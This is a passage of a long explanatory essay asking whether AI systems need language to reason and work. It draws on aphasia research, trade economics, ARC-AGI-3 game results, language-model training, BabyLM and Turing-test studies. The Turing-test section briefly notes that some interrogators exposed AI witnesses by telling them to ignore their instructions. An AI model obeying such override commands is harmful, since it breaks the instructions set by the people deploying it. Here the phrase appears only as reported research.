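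More than a quarter did go back to work. Aphasia ranges from trouble finding the occasional word to an almost complete loss of speech and understanding, and those who returned probably had milder cases on average. They also had advantages that an AI system starting work without language would lack. A joiner with aphasia still knows how to hang a door, and her colleagues know her and will wait while she points.

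### Trade across language barriers

Economists have measured how much a common language adds to trade between countries, usually with a "gravity" model. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and economists then check whether pairs with a common language trade more than predicted. Most studies recorded only whether two countries had the same official language. Melitz and Toubal (2014), in *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, used data on 195 countries to measure separately how likely two people from different countries are to share a native language, how likely they are to share any language they can speak, and how similar the countries' languages are.

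Together, these measures had at least twice the effect on trade of the official-language measure alone. Melitz and Toubal also used them to examine why language matters. A common native language might increase trade because people trust those who resemble them, whereas a common second language mainly helps them understand each other. Ease of communication mattered much more than ethnicity and trust. Translators and interpreters accounted for much of this ease, so firms evidently do a lot of business in languages their own staff do not share.

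Countries with a common language often have a common colonial past, similar laws and many migrants in each other's cities, all of which encourage trade. Statistical controls account for some of these effects. Trade also gives people a reason to learn their customers' language, as the Norwegian merchants did, so some of the link between language and trade comes from trade's effect on language.

eBay provides cleaner evidence. In 2014 it introduced a new machine translation system for listings and searches, which helped Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America find American goods. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) compares American sellers' exports to the affected countries before and after the introduction with exports that the new system did not affect. Exports rose by 10.9%, and the increase was larger for products that take more words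 to describe, as we would expect if translation was the cause. A shift in exchange rates or Latin American tastes at the same time could still distort the figure, and some of the extra sales may have replaced purchases that buyers would have made elsewhere.

Translation software in 2014 was poor by today's standards and clearly had not mastered language. It only had to translate a search term and a listing title well enough for the buyer to recognise what she wanted, because she already knew what a camera lens was and eBay already handled payment and complaints.

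Spanish and English were also an easy pair for machine translation. *The 2020s political economy of machine translation* (Weber, 2020) compares translation to container shipping, which made trade in goods cheaper but did not help every port equally. One Google system from the period had learned from about 2 billion example sentences for its best-supported language pairs and about 35,000 for its worst. Someone selling from Burma to the Basque Country would have gained much less than a seller in Ohio. The 10.9% comes from one weak tool on one website, and language models have since improved translation a great deal, so it is no guide to what current systems could add.

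### How much work uses language?

Another approach is to tally the language requirements of jobs across the economy. The standard source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists the tasks in each job and rates the importance and level of the abilities required, including understanding speech and speaking clearly. For understanding speech, the examples on the level scale range from following a television commercial to following a lecture on advanced physics.

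Two 2023 estimates based on this kind of data differ by a factor of more than two. In *A new era of generative AI for everyone*, the consultancy Accenture sorted work activities by hand according to whether they involve language, and concluded that language tasks take up 62% of working time in the United States. In *The economic potential of generative AI*, the consultancy McKinsey broke about 850 occupations into some 2,100 activities and judged which of 18 capabilities each activity requires. Activities that require an understanding of natural language accounted for 25% of total working time.

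Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between "involves" and "requires". Filling in a delivery form involves language, but a barcode scanner can do the same job. Both figures depend on the judgement of whoever sorted the activities, and neither consultancy tested which tasks people could complete without speaking. Both consultancies also sell advice about AI, which gives them some reason to prefer a large number.

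A more basic difficulty is that these databases describe how people work now, and people use language for almost everything because it takes them almost no effort. A radio dispatcher at an old-fashioned taxi firm, for example, spends the whole shift taking calls and talking to drivers, and any reasonable analyst would count nearly all of that job as language work. Uber's app now does much of it with a map, a price and a button. Most of the dispatcher's job did not require mastery of language, and much of it did not require language at all.

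Time is a poor measure in the other direction as well. Suppose our site manager talks for five hours of an eight-hour day, or 62% of it. Four of those hours might go on instructions and reports that a good menu could handle, half an hour on football, and half an hour on the carpenter's idea and the client's stairs. That last half hour, the only open conversation about the work, is 6% of the day, but if the stairs are in the wrong place, it may be worth more than the rest of the day. To find out how much language a job needs, an analyst would have to know what goes wrong when the worker can't use language, and the occupational databases do not record that.

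### What people share without a common language

All the people in these studies had more in common than a machine and a person have. The Russian and the Norwegian both knew what hunger was and what flour was for. When the Norwegian said goodbye and turned to leave, the Russian understood the threat without needing grammar, presumably because he had done the same thing himself. He could also see the Norwegian's face and hear his tone of voice. Moraes Farias observes that even the legendary silent traders needed common market and moral values, since each side left its goods unguarded within reach of the other. He also cites Sundström, an earlier historian of West African trade, who noted that elsewhere sign language and a wish to be understood seem to have been enough.

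Without shared customs, two sides can complete an exchange and still misunderstand each other. Woodburn imagines an African hunter who leaves meat for a farmer as a friendly act of sharing, while the farmer takes it as tribute from an inferior. Both sides eat, but their different understandings could matter a great deal the first time one of them brings nothing. An AI system without language and the people it works with could misunderstand each other in the same way. The system doesn't need food or have a reputation in the village, and a worker cannot guess its goals by imagining himself in its place. It might therefore need words for things that two human strangers could settle with a look.

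An AI system would also have some help that the strangers lacked. A court will enforce a contract against the company that runs the system, a payment service can hold the money until the goods arrive, and a camera can check whether they did. The system can send a smith a dimensioned drawing of the arrow instead of the leaf a Vedda used, and it can offer a different price to each of a thousand smiths to see who accepts. These things replace part of what custom and trust did for human traders. They work best for the deals that silent barter and pidgins handled, in which both sides can see what they are getting, and they would not have made Stevens's treaties any clearer.

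## Can an AI system reason about many subjects without language?

The Norwegian and the Russian shared hardly any language, but each could think about flour, the weather and the other man's intentions all at once. An AI system that had never learned a language might not be capable of this domain-general reasoning, which means drawing sound inferences across many subjects and combining them.

Suppose rain is due at the building site at three, the concrete truck is an hour late, and the only worker who can finish the slab has just quarrelled with the foreman. To decide whether to pour today, the manager has to combine knowledge of how concrete sets, a calculation of the time left, and a guess about whether the worker will stay late. Ride-hailing software never has to solve a problem like that. If a system can acquire domain-general reasoning only by learning language, it will need language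 for jobs that require such reasoning, even those in which it communicates through prices and menus.

### An older argument about dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* argues that general AI is impossible, because a machine with general intelligence must be able to hold a conversation and no machine can. They therefore thought that the question would never arise in practice.

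Landgrebe and Smith based their first premise largely on the machine's likely uses. They thought that even physical work and paperwork would require language, since a robot that carries goods has to follow spoken instructions and heed warnings, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand the documents. Pennachin and Goertzel (2007), whom they quote, held the contrary view that convincing conversation would be enough to show general intelligence but isn't necessary for it. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a worm one millimetre long, with 302 neurons, would then qualify, because it manages to reproduce in a compost heap. This is a fair objection to the definition, but a stricter one could require much more than the worm can do, such as learning most human jobs, without requiring conversation.

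They gave three reasons for the second premise. First, no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, in which a remark may depend on anything said earlier. Second, conversations vary so much that nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine. Third, speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, and a machine could not learn the unsaid part from the words.

Language models have made this premise outdated. Engineers collected enough text, and the models learned to hold convincing conversations and pick up much of what speakers leave unsaid. The three obstacles were supposed to prevent anything close to mastery of dialogue, so this progress counts against the premise even if no machine has mastered dialogue in its full generality. Without the premise, the argument no longer supports the conclusion that general AI is impossible. The first premise is unaffected, because we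 cannot tell from a machine that both converses and reasons whether it could have reasoned without conversing.

### Rothschild's argument

The philosopher Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, uses the success of language models to argue that language helps with thinking itself. He treats AI development as an enormous experiment in cognitive science. Engineers have trained neural networks on games, pictures, sound and text, and we can look at which of them reason broadly. His argument has four steps:

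1. Language models draw reasonably good inferences across most of the subjects people reason about.
2. No AI system without extensive training on language does so.
3. The best explanation is that language describes situations compactly enough to make general inference tractable, meaning feasible with the computing power available.
4. Language is therefore useful for thinking as well as for communicating.

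To illustrate the first step, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It replied that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. Its answer did not cover the possibility that the roll was standing on end. Rothschild also answers the objection that such a model works in a single domain, text, by imagining a speaker whose English is perfect but whose answers are useless. Asked why American states have different birds as mascots, this speaker says that birds build nests in many states. Language models give relevant answers, so they can do more than produce English.

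The second step is the controversial one. Rothschild grants that networks trained without language recognise faces, drive cars and play Go extremely well, but each works only in a narrow area. A program might need hundreds of hours of practice to learn a game that a person, using general knowledge, can play passably within minutes. No network had learned about physics, causes and people's behaviour just by watching videos, although the internet is full of them. Because animals and human infants reason about several domains without words, Rothschild presents the second step as an observation about current AI that new systems could overturn.

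### The stolen bicycle

Rothschild's example for the third step is a bicycle stolen from outside his office. A friend could send him the words "your bicycle has been stolen" or a 15-second video of the theft. He puts the message at 192 bits, which is 24 letters at 8 bits each (the four spaces would bring it to 224). For the video he assumes a low-quality call at 100 kilobytes per second:

15 seconds × 100,000 bytes × 8 bits = 12,000,000 bits

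That is 62,500 times as much data. The same space would hold about half of *War and Peace*.

The video also contains more information than the sentence, such as the thief's face and how the lock broke, but almost all of it is irrelevant if the owner only needs to know whether to take the bus home. A system reasoning from the video must first find the theft among the pixels and then work out what follows from it, while a system given the sentence can skip the first step.

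Text is easier to predict than images for a similar reason. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chooses among 100,000 candidates for the next one. A picture of only 10 by 10 squares, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible versions. Rothschild adds that predictability matters more than the number of possibilities, and that text is very predictable.

According to Rothschild, language is unusual in being both compact and able to describe almost any subject. Neither property is enough on its own. Chess notation is compact but can describe only chess, and a large neural network can in principle represent almost anything but has to learn the useful abstractions itself.

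The bicycle comparison proves less than the huge ratio suggests. Five words are enough only because the reader already knows what bicycles, owners and thieves are, and the ratio doesn't show how a learner acquires that knowledge. Rothschild partly accepts this. He says that language models benefit from both language itself and the huge amount of information people have expressed in it, and that a model cannot learn one without the other.

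Another part of the explanation, according to Lupyan and colleagues, is that the abstractions in a culture's vocabulary are far easier to learn than to invent. The word "stolen" combines ownership, consent and intention, so a model that learns to use it correctly has learned a distinction that is not visible in an image. Lupyan and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, even though their other experience was the same. They also point out that the network design behind language models works for classifying images too. If so, the design alone does not explain why language models are so general, and their training data is a likelier cause.

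They also predict that AI systems trained without language could match the intelligence of animals, but would struggle with analogies, with a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and with learning the wide range of skills that people pick up for reasons other than survival.

### Reasoning after losing language

Studies of the human brain, however, suggest that people can reason without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe people with severe aphasia who can still work out what caused an event, follow what somebody else believes and find their way around. The brain's language areas are also largely inactive when healthy people do arithmetic or think about somebody else's beliefs. Language can stay mostly intact when reasoning is impaired, as in people with Williams syndrome, who often have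 an intellectual disability but speak almost typically. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language mainly transmits thoughts and knowledge, and that no form of thought tested so far requires it.

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on logic, where one might most expect thought to depend on sentences. They studied two people, S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia after extensive brain damage. Both scored at or near chance on grammar tests and had marked difficulty with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", in which only the grammar shows who splashed whom. In one task, the two saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, in line with people without aphasia. On geometric pattern puzzles,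 they solved 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy volunteers. When logical arguments became harder, the volunteers were slower and made more mistakes, but their language areas did not become more active.

Two people are a small sample, although one clear case is enough to show that something is possible. A bigger limitation is that S.A. and G.S. lost their language in their forties and may have already used it to learn to reason. Kean and colleagues say that their results do not address this. S.A. may also still have known many words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes a patient S.A., apparently the same person, who could not name any pictures aloud but did well at matching words to pictures and to synonyms. The evidence that logic does not need grammar is therefore stronger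 than the evidence that it does not need vocabulary, and Lupyan's argument is mainly about vocabulary.

Lupyan and colleagues reply to Fedorenko by citing studies of larger groups, including *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015). In one test, patients sorted cards by a rule they had to work out from being told "correct" or "incorrect", and the examiner kept changing the rule without saying so. The 46 stroke patients with aphasia found an average of 2.6 of the six possible rules, while the 35 without aphasia found 4.4. Patients who understood speech better also did better at the sorting. In another group of 60 patients, those with aphasia did much worse than those without at arranging pictures into a story (35% against 61%) but nearly as well at matching faces (81% against 84%).

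Patients with aphasia also had far more brain damage. In the picture study, their injuries averaged 136 cubic centimetres, against 32 for the other patients. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the size of an injury does not show which neighbouring areas it reached. Kean and colleagues suggest that damage to those areas explains the poorer reasoning, since strokes also affect tissue outside the language network. The averages and the two exceptional patients are compatible if adults can reason without language but often reason better with it.

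### Growing up without language

A deaf child whose hearing parents do not sign may go for years with almost no language. Such a child is a closer comparison for an AI system that never had language than somebody who lost it at 48. Lupyan and colleagues note that these children struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Fedorenko and colleagues emphasise that people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and build a rich knowledge of the world, although some of these abilities come late.

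Baldo and colleagues describe an extreme case, a deaf woman they call Chelsea, who had no language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She scored average or above at spotting what was missing from a picture and copying patterns with blocks, but she consistently failed to arrange pictures into a story. On a test with coloured patterns, she solved every item that only required completing a design, but only 20% of those that required reasoning about relations.

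Chelsea had also had no schooling. Her parents, who had left school after the sixth and ninth grades, scored normally on the same kinds of test, so a short education probably does not fully explain her results. But for 32 years nobody had been able to tell her a story, explain a mistake or answer a question. We therefore cannot tell from her results whether she lacked a tool for thinking or just the information that other people get through talk.

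Chelsea had nevertheless done household chores and taken care of her younger siblings. Anyone who minds small children has to think about hot stoves, hunger and mischief together, which is domain-general reasoning. The human evidence therefore rules out the strong claim that broad reasoning is impossible without language. Rothschild makes the weaker claim that language makes some inferences much easier, and he accepts that people, unlike language models, start life with a great deal of structure from evolution. An engineer who trains a network from scratch can't count on that structure, so her case is weak evidence about how hard it would be to build a machine that reasons broadly without language.

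### Games without instructions

Rothschild describes results that would refute his view, all involving systems trained without language. One would be a system that learns new video and board games as fast as people do. Another would be a system that continues videos sensibly, so that objects fall, people pursue their goals, and the number of cups on a table stays the same.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI competitions, describes a test closely related to the first one, made up of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim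 that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all.

The score rewards learning quickly. For each level that a system completes, it is roughly

(number of actions by a good human player ÷ number of actions by the AI system)²

If the person needed 10 actions, a system that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more.

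In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports how much those changes helped an earlier model. Neither setup teaches the model the rules of a game, so both sets of results count as fast learning.

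Rothschild wrote in June 2025 that no AI system could learn a new game as fast as humans do. That is no longer true, but his main claim still stands, because he was asking for a system trained without language. The games contain no words, but the models playing them were trained on vast amounts of text, and even their instruction to win is in English. The results strengthen the first step of his argument but do not test the second.

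They do provide some evidence about the third step, because compact descriptions helped the models a great deal. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Opus 5 scored 99.9 on the 25 public games when it built explicit symbolic models of how each game worked, compared with 40.7 on the standard setup without code. Both scores are for the same games, though these are easier than the private ones. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the harder private games in March, cleared every level of these imitations, with a median of 24 steps compared with 23 for people. The imitations were not exact, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape.

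These compact descriptions were logical rules, code, a private shorthand and short strings, not ordinary English. Fedorenko and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can reduce a picture of nine objects to the word "nine" or just as well to the numeral 9. Reasoning may need compact symbols of some kind, and language may be only one source of them. Rothschild could reply that a notation invented for one game is useless for the next, and that every model that invented these notations had first learned from text. To decide between these views, we would need a system that invents good notations for many subjects without having learned a language.

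### Systems trained without words

Several prominent video and robot systems do not qualify for Rothschild's tests because they rely on language training, so even strong performance from them would not refute him. He notes that OpenAI's video generator Sora relied on a language model. Google DeepMind built its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini, which learned from text.

DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner et al., 2025), is a better candidate. It learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to practise. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it found diamonds in the game Minecraft without any human examples. But it trains a new network for each task, so although the learning method is general, it does not carry knowledge from one game to the next.

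Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues presented in 2025, comes closer to reasoning without language. It learned from over a million hours of internet video before its makers connected it to a language model. When part of a video is missing, the model predicts a summary of that part in terms of features it has learned, rather than the pixels, so it can leave out irrelevant detail such as the exact movement of leaves. Rothschild assigns this job of summarizing to language. After training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of the model controlled robot arms in two laboratories it had never seen, picking up objects and putting them down to match a picture of the goal.

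V-JEPA 2 is evidence that a network can form useful abstractions without words and apply them in a new place. But all its successes concern how things move and what people are physically doing. It could perhaps predict that wet concrete will slump, but nothing in its results suggests it could work out the overtime or judge whether an angry worker will stay. DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2 both fall well short of Rothschild's tests.

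### An unequal comparison

Companies have invested far more in language-based systems than in wordless ones, so the second step of Rothschild's argument may partly reflect that difference in funding. He replies that game-playing has been a major area of commercial research and that video is abundant. His reply shows that companies have worked on wordless systems, but not that they have worked on them as hard as on language-based ones. The performance gap also explains some of the funding gap, since investors prefer the approach that works, so the effects of funding and performance are hard to separate.

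In March 2026, the leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games, but by September GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on the adapted setup. If six months can change that much, the lack of a system in 2025 that could reason about many subjects without language is weak evidence that nobody can build one. It is better evidence that language was the easier way to achieve broad reasoning first.

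Lupyan and colleagues describe a direct test in which researchers would train some networks on language and others only on non-linguistic data, then compare them systematically on wordless versions of the same tasks. Both groups could have the same network design and computing power, but an equal amount of data is harder to define. At Rothschild's rate of 100 kilobytes per second, a million hours of video comes to 360 terabytes. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, come to 40 terabytes. By that measure, V-JEPA 2's training set was nine times as large as a big language model's, though most of the footage showed things like leaves, walls and sky. To match the amount of useful information instead, researchers would have to decide in advance which details matter. People already make that choice, imperfectly, whenever they write something down.

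## How do systems learn language from text, and how well do they use it?

Before researchers trained networks on text, they tried to write down the rules of language and the facts of everyday life themselves. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in typed English. It could find a block taller than the one it was holding, put it in a box, and explain why it had moved something else first. This worked because the table held so little that Winograd could describe everything on it. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was an attempt to write down common sense in general. Its staff entered millions of statements by hand, such as that people stop buying things once they die. The work had no end, because most statements had exceptions that needed their own statements, and any ordinary conversation soon reached a subject that nobody had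 described.

### Predicting the next token

A language model starts with no rules of grammar and no facts. Its designers build a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The crew poured the slab", and each word is one token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

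| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | crew | 1% | 4.61 |
| The crew | poured | 2% | 3.91 |
| The crew poured | the | 50% | 0.69 |
| The crew poured the | slab | 20% | 1.61 |

The total loss is 10.82, or about 2.70 per token. Researchers often convert the average into a "perplexity", here e^2.70 ≈ 15, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 15 equally likely tokens each time. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If training on enough similar sentences raises the probability of "slab" to 40%, its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.92. Serrano and colleagues point out that the idea of predicting the next word is decades old.

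Grammar gets a model only part of the way to 40%. Almost any noun is grammatical after "The crew poured the", including "violin", so to favour "slab" the model has to learn something about what crews pour. Keeping track of what Piotr believed and wanted helps a model continue "Piotr hid the drill because he thought Marek would". A letter that begins "Dear Mr Hansen" and complains about an unpaid invoice will probably not end with "Love". Facts, intentions and conventions all make text more predictable, so once a model has made the easy gains from grammar, it can reduce its loss further only by learning them.

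Training on text teaches some facts better than others. A fact that appears in one document out of a billion contributes almost nothing to the total loss, so a model may never learn it. Training also rewards predicting what people write, which is sometimes false. If most web pages repeat the same mistake about curing concrete, the model with the lowest loss will repeat it too.

### From continuing text to answering

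After this first stage, a model continues text, but its continuation may not be helpful. Given the question "How do I protect fresh concrete from frost?", it may add a second question instead of answering, because people on building forums often ask two at once. Developers therefore train it further.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way of doing this. The company trained a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. It trained each specialist first on examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Finally, DeepSeek combined the specialists by training a single model to match their probabilities on text that the single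 model had written.

This later training mostly changes what the model does with language, so it affects functional competence more than formal competence. Little of it concerns grammar, which the model has already learned. Developers have also begun to mix the two stages. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model whose developers added instruction-style examples towards the end of the first stage.

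### The data bill

DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. A.X K2 learned from about 8.2 trillion, and another South Korean model from about 12.5 trillion, as *Motif 3* (2026) reports. Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). At roughly 0.8 words per token, V4-Pro's training text comes to about 26 trillion words, roughly 300,000 times the most a child would hear by that age.

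That ratio overstates how bad models are at learning language. A child also sees what people are pointing at, and the model's text includes computer code, mathematics and many languages. The model also learns more law and chemistry from that text than any twelve-year-old has learned.

The BabyLM challenge, a contest run since 2023, helps separate how much text a model needs to learn language from how much it needs to learn everything else. Teams train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. For the first contest, the organisers supplied children's books, film subtitles, transcribed conversations and some Wikipedia articles. The winning design did better on the contest's tests than Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words.

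Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared the best results so far. On the grammar test BLiMP, the top model scored 0.81 after 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. Individual people score close to 0.9. Models can therefore learn most of the grammar that BLiMP covers from the first 10 million words.

Some constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "The crane that is broken is red" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front rather than the first, which requires a sense of the sentence's structure. Small models trained on as much language as a child encounters did little better than chance at forming questions, whatever text they learned from. Training on conversations with children did not consistently help. On BLiMP, models trained on 4.3 million words of these conversations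 scored the same as models trained on Wikipedia. Most of the small models also had an advantage over children because they went through the same text three to ten times.

In 2024 the organisers of the BabyLM contest added a track that combined text with images, but no entry in that track beat their baseline models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). The 2026 contest adds Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Children are still much better at learning a language from little input. But if 100 million words are enough for a model to pass most of the BLiMP grammar test, large models probably use the trillions of other words they train on mainly to learn knowledge, reasoning and style.

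### How much text is left?

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for quality and for using the same text more than once. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would be 11% of the 300 trillion.

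The same research group had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It changed its estimate after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and scientific papers, and that a model can be trained on the same text several times without much harm. However, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that this repetition eventually leads to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at anything new. Computing power is also still growing faster than the supply of text. Developers have responded by generating artificial text, which is already part of the training data for A.X K2.

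AI systems have already learned English, so a shortage of text would mainly slow further improvement. It is a more serious problem for languages that have little text to begin with.

### Five minutes of conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by having people type messages to it and to a human, then guess which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. A system that nobody could distinguish from a person would be judged human half the time.

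Across 1,023 games, interrogators tried to identify the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time with the same persona. When the two models were instructed only to convince the interrogator that they were human, they won 36% and 38% of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, won 23%.

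ELIZA's result is a reason to be cautious about the judges' verdicts. One interrogator chose ELIZA as the human because the other witness, who was the actual human, was more hostile than the interrogator hoped a person would be. Most interrogators made small talk, and they often based their verdicts on style. The most successful interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or typed commands such as telling it to ignore its instructions, but few people tried either approach.

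The persona's large effect suggests that sounding like a particular kind of person mattered more than knowledge or reasoning. The median game lasted only eight messages, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model. The test shows that models can pass for competent adults in a short, casual chat, but it is weaker evidence about a two-hour site meeting, where people refer back to what they said an hour ago and lose money if they misunderstand one another.

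Examining students is closer to real work. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their code over 546 sittings, in two languages and with no staff in the room. A person would have needed about 146 hours to hold the same examinations. The system cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. It also required about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time over the semester and a few hours to review the topics for each exercise. Nobody checked the grades before the system recorded them. Students filed 23 appeals from 461 grades (about 5%), and 13 of the appeals came from one recurring error. The appeals probably miss some mistakes, because a student whose grade is too high has no reason to complain.

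### Filling in what is missing

People leave a lot unsaid. A foreman who says it is getting dark may want the crew to pack up or to fetch the lamps, and the crew has to work out which from the situation. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested an extreme version of this ability to use context. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with random nonsense, but kept the word order, endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", and small words such as "the" and "with". They then asked language models to translate the result into ordinary English.

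On its own, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. When it appeared in a longer passage that was also mostly nonsense, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Another passage was a sports article from the same day, so the model could not have seen it in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that it was about American football and that a team was offering a player a one-year deal for $12 million. The numbers had not been replaced, which must have helped. In a third passage, a forum user asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first turned this into a question about MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef and got nearly everything else right.

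Such results are hard to explain if a model only repeats what it has read. But they are only a few examples, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had yet to publish their full results. Gemini also made mistakes. In the football article, it turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth" and named the wrong teams. Such mistakes matter at work because the translation reads smoothly throughout, so a reader without the original would not know which parts the model had guessed.

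The Turing test used only text, but a system working with live speech on a building site would also have to pick words out of engine noise and tell a pause from the end of a sentence. A model that is good at filling gaps could be dangerous there, because it could turn a half-heard order into a sensible one that nobody gave. It would need to ask for the order again, as a cautious crane operator does.

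### Languages with little text

The tests described so far were mostly in English, but many building workers are more comfortable in another language. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of training texts in more than 45 languages, scaled to the amount of language a child encounters. The lowest tier has only a million words per language, no more than a child hears in six months.

Measuring a model's ability in such languages is also difficult. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses curriculum documents, teachers' guides and schoolbooks to test whether models know the facts about a language that children meet when they learn to read. Every question is in English, even though the questions are about other languages, because a model that misread a question might fail even if it knew the answer. This makes sense for a tool that a teacher uses in English to prepare local lessons,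 but a model could do well on the test and still be unable to talk to a bricklayer in his own language.

### Right once or right every time

An average score can hide how often a system fails at something easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models several times on each of 544 questions that most people can answer, grouped into sets of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the related questions. The weakest model scored 19% on this stricter measure, although even the weaker models nearly always got at least one try right.

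The questions are harder for models than a random sample of simple questions would be, because each set was developed from a question that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly. About 73% of the wrong answers were on visual problems, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them. The exam therefore penalizes weak vision more than weak language skills, though a system that watches a site through cameras needs both abilities.

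The wording of a question can also greatly affect how well models answer it. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) contains 236 questions on literary and linguistic analysis. On one question, 17 models averaged 62% with the original wording and 4% on versions apparently reworded by another model. On another, rewording raised the average from 12% to 44%. These are extreme cases, and a careless rewording may have changed what the question meant.

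A small error rate adds up over a working day. If a system gets each instruction right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through a day of 50 instructions without a mistake about one day in five (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Human managers make mistakes too, and an experienced crew catches many of them. But one AI system's errors may not be independent. A foreman's mistake affects only one site, while the AI examiner repeated the same error with student after student.

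### What else the text contains

A model that had learned only grammar and word definitions could not have recovered the football contract or the smoked beef. The model also needed to know that teams sign players for a year at a time, roughly what they pay, and which foods look like sandwich meat but might need cooking. Models learn these facts from the same text and by the same method as they learn grammar.

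This is a considerable advantage for a system that is supposed to direct people or trade with them. Ride-hailing software needs data from millions of trips to predict which offers drivers will accept. A language model has already been trained on people's complaints about their pay, advertisements for their jobs and arguments over what counts as a fair day's work. Even without having dealt with any carpenters, it can give a rough account of what they do, what they charge and what annoys them, and can predict that most won't start noisy work early on a Sunday.

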